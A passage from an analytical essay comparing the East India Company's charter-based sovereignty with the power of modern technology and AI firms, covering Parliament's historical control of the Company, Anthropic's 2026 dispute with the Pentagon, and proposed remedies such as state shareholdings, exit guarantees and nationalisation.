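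Terzi and Marcuzzi look for corporate territory in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate any part of space but has no enforcement mechanism. Since 2015, American law has held that extracting resources is not appropriation, and SpaceX has meanwhile claimed scarce orbital slots and radio frequencies. They liken this to a royal charter, which was also a "unilateral claim dressed up as law". They concede that SpaceX will not soon tax or rule anyone in space, because nobody lives there. Stern's argument depends on the Company's authority over people, so a monopoly in empty space resembles the Company's trading privileges more than its government.

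### Rules for users

More than three billion people use Facebook each month, under rules that its owner, Meta, writes and enforces. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Princeton, told The Week that large technology companies are "in some ways" quasi-sovereign, and cited Meta's decisions about WhatsApp and Instagram, Apple's control of its app store and Google's advertising policies. The historian Jill Lepore went further in an interview with Scientific American, describing an "Artificial State" in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent.

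The Company also made rules, on matters including taverns and umbrellas, and could execute people who broke its laws. A platform can remove a user, a post or an app. Removal may ruin a business that depends on the app store, and appealing to the company that made the decision is not much like appealing to a court. But the sanction is still exclusion from a service. Users can also leave a platform, though they lose something by doing so, more easily than the inhabitants of St Helena could leave their island in the South Atlantic.

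The Week describes two cases that provide a good test of how courts treated the two kinds of company, although it does not present them that way. In 1791 the nawab of Arcot sued the Company in London over a debt. The court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over a dispute between two powers acting as independent sovereigns, and it described the Company's power as "in fact that of a state". In 2019 the Indian government asked the Supreme Court of India to make Meta help decrypt messages. Meta refused, and its lawyer argued that Indian law did not require decryption and that the company kept its servers abroad. Though unhelpful to the government, this was a private company's argument about what the law required. Meta did not claim to be a sovereign outside the court's authority, as the Company had successfully done.

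Ehrlich compares how the East India Company and tech companies justify their power. After the Company conquered Bengal, many people in Britain and India doubted that a trading company could govern it. Warren Hastings, whom the directors appointed governor in 1772, tried to win over both audiences by supporting European and Indian scholars and founding a college, the Calcutta Madrasa. The Company's advocates kept citing its services to knowledge until the 1850s. Ehrlich sees a parallel in Google's stated mission "to organize the world's information". In an interview with Venkat in *CASI Deep Dive*, he says he would not call the Company the Google of its day, but he thinks the old debates are useful because a company that justifies itself by its promises becomes answerable for them. He notes that critics who held the Company to its promises did better than critics who dismissed those promises.

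In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, Slobodian sees AI companies seeking public consent in a similar way, and mentions proposals for an "AI constitution", new social safety nets and a public wealth fund. The comparison holds up well, partly because it is modest, since a company can need public approval without governing anyone.

### Systems that others need

Indy Johar accepts most of these differences but still thinks the comparison holds. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Company-State*, Johar grants that few modern firms officially rule land or levy taxes, but calls their quasi-sovereignty "infrastructural" because whole countries and their governments rely on systems the firms control. Johar calls the Company a "useful historical rhyme" and a warning. The passage uses the term company-state but does not cite Stern.

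Governments depend on tech firms for access to space and for cloud computing. According to Terzi and Marcuzzi, SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit has risen from under 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent. When Musk quarrelled with President Trump in 2025, he threatened to cut off the American government's access to the International Space Station. Sarah Logan, in the forum by Atal and colleagues, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 63 per cent of the world market for cloud computing. Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud.

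Utrata explains in the same forum that this differs from lobbying because the owner of a computer system can turn it off without persuading an official to act. In the Starlink episode, no Ukrainian official had to agree. She expects other technology firms might threaten to do the same with government cloud services. This power also differs from the Company's hold over shipping between Europe and Asia, which Dalrymple puts at about three-quarters of the tonnage in the 1820s. Losing a shipping route would have hurt a government's revenue, but losing its computer systems could stop it from working at all.

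Stern's own research gives the infrastructural reply some support, since it suggests that a company without formal territory may still govern. He found that British companies in Latin America held power along a railway corridor or on a mahogany plantation, in places that historians had assigned to Britain's "informal" empire. He told Chasing Leviathan that this power did not necessarily feel informal to the people subject to it. *The Ideology of the Imperial Corporation*, which compares the East India Company with the Royal Niger Company, likewise argues that the division between formal and informal empire has hidden other forms of imperial power.

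Taxes and courts are harder to fit into the comparison with the East India Company. The economist Yanis Varoufakis calls what platforms charge "cloud rent", and The Week likens it to tax. But people owe a tax whether or not they want what it pays for, whereas an app developer owes Apple nothing until it sells through Apple's store. Atal reports a possible exception, that Amazon collects its own taxes from residents of new towns around its warehouses. If that is right, it is closer to the Company's government than anything SpaceX does in orbit, though on a tiny scale. A cloud company can paralyse a ministry but cannot summon a country's citizens to a hearing, and Indonesia's government still decides who may enter the country.

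The power to withhold a system is therefore mostly a power over governments. A company can use it to force them to bargain, and using it in wartime can lead to deaths, but it does not give the company the authority to command the people those governments rule. States can also block digital services or coerce the providers, and Slobodian points out that their ability to do so has grown over the past twenty years. He thinks calling the problem of corporate power an "empire" is harmless but "adds little analytically".

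Johar says the company-state is returning as a "distributed ecology" of corporations, financial institutions, platforms, security agencies and public authorities. Another difficulty with this version is that no member of the ecology has to be a company-state in Phillips and Sharman's sense, with its own charter and sovereign powers. Johar's description is closer to layered sovereignty, which Stern would probably find more familiar than the idea of a Californian company as a new East India Company.

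### The supposed threshold

Several of these writers warn that a business can turn into a state. Dalrymple writes that "there can come a point when a corporation stops being just a company", and that this threshold is "astonishingly hard to recross". Terzi and Marcuzzi fear that SpaceX will follow the path to "what the East India Company became". A passage on the blog (Roughly) Daily describes commercial efficiency turning into imperial government so gradually that few contemporaries noticed. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), the political scientist Allison Stanger thinks AI companies are repeating the process much faster.

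Stern set out to correct this story of traders becoming rulers. Dalrymple's own essay complicates it, because he also says that the charter authorised the Company to found colonies and wage war from the start. Inkstick Media's *The Company and the State* dates its right to raise soldiers and to make or break peace to 1661. On either date, the Company had military powers long before it ruled Bengal. In the 1680s, the lawyers for the interloper Thomas Sandys were already calling it "a sort of republic".

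If Stern is right, the East India Company is not a precedent for an ordinary business gradually becoming a government, because its charter gave it the power to make laws and punish people from the start. Modern technology firms get no such powers when they register. Somebody who thinks AI firms will become states therefore needs another example, or an explanation of how a firm without these powers would acquire them.

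Stern's account also suggests that a company can start governing before it has a private army or conquers a province. The early East India Company governed through licences, town councils and local courts, and most of this looked mundane. On Stern's view, a government's decision to hand over this kind of authority, as Nevada's governor proposed to do, deserves attention even when the firm or district is small.

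A weaker version of the threshold idea is compatible with this. Srivastava's evidence suggests that the Company began to claim sovereignty as its own right only after it conquered Bengal, and Stern accepts that the conquest gave it far more to govern. Roughly 20 million people paid taxes in Bengal and its neighbouring provinces, and they had good reason to regard 1765 as a turning point even if the directors had thought of themselves as a government since the 1680s. But those taxpayers saw a change of ruler, which does not show that a company will start to rule once it is rich enough. Dalrymple compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's annual output, but wealth and strength are poor guides to whether a company governs, since the Company governed Bombay in the 1680s with a tiny garrison.

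## Who controls whom: governments, AI firms and the proposed remedies

For much of its history, the East India Company and the British government needed each other. Caplan and Mateen, in *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign*, describe an exchange in which the Crown received revenue, rare goods and influence abroad, while the Company received protection, legitimacy and the backing of state force. The Company also paid for its privileges with loans, and by 1744 the government owed it £4.2 million. After the Company gained control of Bengal's taxes, ministers wanted a share, and the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year from 1767.

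Many politicians also had a personal stake in the Company. Members of Parliament held shares, and according to Dalrymple, more than a fifth of the Company's directors sat in Parliament at some point. By the end of the century, he writes, the Company was spending about £8.5 million a year in Britain, equal to a quarter of what the government spent.

### How Parliament took control

In 1772 the Company ran out of money. A famine had killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, the share price had collapsed, and a banking crisis was spreading from London to the rest of Europe. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and capped its dividend until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year limited the directors' freedom to run India. It named a governor-general and four councillors, set up a royal court at Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence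 from India. The Act worked badly, partly because three of the councillors regularly outvoted the governor-general for two years.

Parliament also passed the Tea Act in 1773, which let the Company ship its unsold tea directly to America. Parliament therefore restrained the Company and legislated to keep it solvent in the same year. Dalrymple says the act cost Britain thirteen colonies, though that seems a lot to attribute to one law.

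Expensive wars in India and another request for financial help led to the India Act of 1784. A more drastic bill had failed the year before, when George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject it. The 1784 Act let the directors keep control of trade and most appointments but took away their final say over government. A new Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, could read and rewrite the directors' orders on war, revenue and administration. Prosecuting individuals achieved less. The Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the former governor-general, but the Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial.

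The Company's privileges came up for renewal every twenty years from 1793. In 1813 manufacturers and merchants outside London wanted access to Indian markets, and Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India, leaving it a monopoly only on tea and the China trade. The 1813 Act also affirmed the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territories, which settled in law a claim that the directors had contested since the conquest of Bengal. In 1833, when free trade was in favour, Parliament ended the China monopoly too and stopped the Company from trading altogether. The Company went on governing India in trust for the Crown, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend from Indian taxes.

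The uprising of 1857 ended that arrangement. Under the Government of India Act of 1858, the Crown took over the Company's territories and army, and a minister in London replaced both the directors and the Board of Control. By then the Company no longer traded and had been taking ministers' orders for more than seventy years.

### Two accounts of dependence today

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) object to treating governments and AI firms simply as rivals. In their framework, a state can strengthen or weaken a firm, and a firm can do either to a state. They offer a case study of each.

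The European Union weakens firms through laws such as the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover. The Trump administration has strengthened them by removing rules and promoting Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, strengthens the Chinese state because it censors its model's answers on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and because surveillance systems that send data to the security services use its technology.

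Their example of a firm weakening a state is less convincing. Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election, but that was one state acting against another on a company's platform. Singh and Reuel concede that they cannot tell whether firms like Meta undermine states deliberately or only give others the means to do so. They also have no measure of how much power anyone gained or lost. The framework therefore classifies cases better than it explains them, and some cases fit two categories at once. The loan of 1773 strengthened the Company, but because the Company needed the money, Parliament could insist on the Regulating Act, which weakened it.

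Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they leave out later effects, such as a government becoming dependent on the firm that runs its surveillance. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is entirely about this kind of dependence, in countries that cannot audit, copy or refuse the AI systems they use. It proposes a "Dependency Erosion Pipeline", in which a country comes to rely on a foreign lab's models, the lab gains the power to set norms there as a result, and the country eventually loses its "cognitive sovereignty", roughly its ability to think and decide for itself.

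The historical evidence for this sequence is the Company's supposed path from trade to government, the story Stern set out to correct. The Company's treaties with Indian rulers would be a better precedent. Under these "subsidiary alliances", a ruler paid for Company troops on his territory and gave up independent diplomacy. The Nizam of Hyderabad signed one in 1798 and disbanded his French-officered regiments. In 1801 the Company made the nawab of Awadh hand over about half his territory to pay for its soldiers. These rulers did lose their independence by relying on a supplier, but one with an army in their country. Since an AI lab has no such army, the last stage of the sequence needs another explanation.

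An episode in June 2026 supports the first stage and complicates the rest. *When Intelligence Becomes a Restricted Dependency* (Pradeep, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the US government directed it to suspend access by foreign nationals. Customers abroad who had built on those models were dependent on them, but the US government made the decision that cut them off.

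### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, is a more direct test of whether a government can control an AI lab. The Department had used Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025. Anthropic eventually agreed to drop all its special restrictions except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

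In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. WBHM's *Deadline looms as Anthropic rejects Pentagon demands it remove AI safeguards* reports that he raised the possibility of cancelling the company's contract, and Lawfare reports that he also threatened to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act.

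Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a "supply chain risk". This label let the Department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Department work. The government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company.

The Department made two designations under different laws, and the law firm Jones Walker explains that each went to a different court. In August a federal judge in California set aside the one made under a narrower defence statute. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

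The D.C. Circuit case depended on a 2018 law about the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as it should. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department could not keep using old versions for ever. It also held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, though it had no reason to think they were bad. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

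Hegseth thought Anthropic was interfering in decisions that belonged to the government. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he told Amodei that no company would dictate the terms on which the Pentagon made operational decisions, or object to individual uses of its technology. He brought up a claim that Anthropic had questioned Palantir about the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied this, although media reports that Anthropic later filed in court said the company had raised concerns.

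If Anthropic did question the raid, it went further than setting terms of sale in advance. But it did not stop the raid, and there is no sign that it tried. The company says that once Claude is running on classified systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut it down", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If so, Anthropic had less control over an operation already under way than Musk had over Starlink's coverage near Crimea.

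Dalrymple draws the opposite conclusion, that the American state "retains the whip hand when it chooses to crack it". The September ruling, issued after he wrote, supports him, and that month the Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) had reported in March that some officials privately wanted to keep Claude, which the military was using extensively in the Iran war. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to the company that "we are very close here". But the Pentagon had contracts with three other AI labs, whereas Parliament in 1773 had no other company that could govern Bengal.

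The dispute began as a disagreement over a contract, but the Department could threaten suppliers in a way no private customer could. The D.C. Circuit majority came close to treating it as an ordinary contract dispute when it found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys elsewhere, and Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Department passed over the ordinary procurement channels in favour of a rarely used security law. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

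So far the evidence favours Dalrymple's reading. Anthropic has defended itself by claiming rights to free speech and due process, which protect private parties against a government, and it has won in one court and lost in another. Dalrymple also notices that Parliament intervened in 1773 to restrain a company's violence, whereas the Trump administration intervened to remove a company's own limits on violence, which makes the comparison awkward.

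### What a government can withhold

AI labs are registered companies, which normally last until somebody winds them up, and they hold no charter that a government could refuse to renew. Before the later renewals of the Company's charter, parliamentary committees spent months taking evidence on its record, and the directors had to bargain knowing that the Company could lose its privileges on a fixed date. A government that wants concessions from an AI lab has to threaten it with something other than non-renewal.

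Losing a government contract is a weaker threat than losing a charter, because the firm loses a customer but keeps the right to trade. Contracts still matter to investors. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Export rules can affect more of a firm's business, since they can close every foreign market at once, as the June directive suggests.

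Singh and Reuel add physical inputs to the list. A state could restrict a firm's access to advanced chips, publicly backed computing or the electricity grid. The US government already restricts chip exports to China, but doing the same to an American lab would be drastic. Private companies own much of the American grid, so the government would first need the legal power to order a disconnection.

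A licence that expired would be the closest substitute for a charter. SpaceX needs federal licences for its launches and radio frequencies, but the United States does not generally require a licence to develop or sell AI models. The president and the departments hold most of the existing powers and can use them quickly, with little warning. Anthropic received its formal notice eight days after Hegseth's ultimatum. That speed is useful in an emergency, but it also makes the powers easier to use as punishment, as the California judge thought had happened.

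### The remedies and the Company's record

Dalrymple concludes from the Company's history that "only robust legislation can tame corporations". He counts 85 years from the first serious attempt to the last, and blames the delay on the Company's lobby in Parliament. His count makes legislation look slower than it was, since the Board of Control had the final say from 1784. It also makes legislation look more effective than it was, since Parliament gained control of the Company without making it any less violent. The 1784 Act declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation", but the Company conquered most of the rest of India over the next few decades. Ministers were often content to keep what their distant governors-general had won.

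In Dalrymple's other example, the state acted much faster. In 2020, days after Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators, the authorities cancelled the share offering of his company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. This shows that a state can control a large corporation, but it is weak evidence for legislation as a remedy, because Xi Jinping did not have to win a vote.

Terzi and Marcuzzi would rather limit the state's dependence on a firm than break the firm up. With SpaceX in mind, they suggest a government-appointed director or a minority shareholding, like the stake the United States recently took in the chipmaker Intel. They cite as precedents the Portuguese and French crowns, which held shares in their own chartered companies and so had some control from within. In 2026 the chief of the AI lab OpenAI also reportedly offered the US government a minority stake,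 of about 5 per cent.

These are discouraging precedents, since Phillips and Sharman largely blame royal interference for the failure of both. In Britain, the £400,000 a year that the Treasury received from 1767 gave it a direct interest in the Company's taxes on Bengal, shortly before the famine there. A government that owned 5 per cent of an AI lab would have few votes and a financial reason to let the lab grow. A seat on the board is the better half of the proposal because it would give the government information, but a government can get information without owning shares, as the Board of Control did by reading the Company's dispatches.

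Britain finally nationalised the East India Company in 1858, a remedy that the technology writers Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders have discussed for AI. Nationalisation settled who was in charge but changed much less in India, where many of the same officials went on collecting the same taxes. The Company's directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the council that advised the new minister, and Indian revenues went on paying the Company's debts and its shareholders' dividends. Dalrymple says that India's economic exploitation in the service of British interests "continued much as before".

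This is a serious objection to nationalising AI labs, and to some extent to every remedy that gives the state more power. The takeover of 1858 solved a problem for the British government, but the people the Company had ruled got another ruler they had not chosen. A nationalised lab could not coerce a government by withholding its systems, but it also could not refuse, as Anthropic did, to help with mass surveillance. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one fears the company or the government more.

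*The Invisible Charter* starts with the people who depend on a system. It proposes more equal access to computing power, compulsory transparency about how models behave, and "exit guarantees", which would presumably ensure that a country could move its services to another supplier. The subsidiary alliances suggest that such guarantees are worth seeking, since the Nizam could play French officers off against British ones until he signed away the right to employ the French. The alliances also show how hard the guarantees would be to enforce, because a ruler with the Company's troops at his capital could not hold the Company to a promise.

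A modern government could enforce a contract with an AI lab more easily than that, unless the lab's own government intervened. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that states that rely on laws and standards, with no computing capacity of their own, remain exposed to "unilateral withdrawal". An exit guarantee would give such a state time to switch to another model, if a good one were available. If the only good alternatives were other American models, a single US export order could cover them all.
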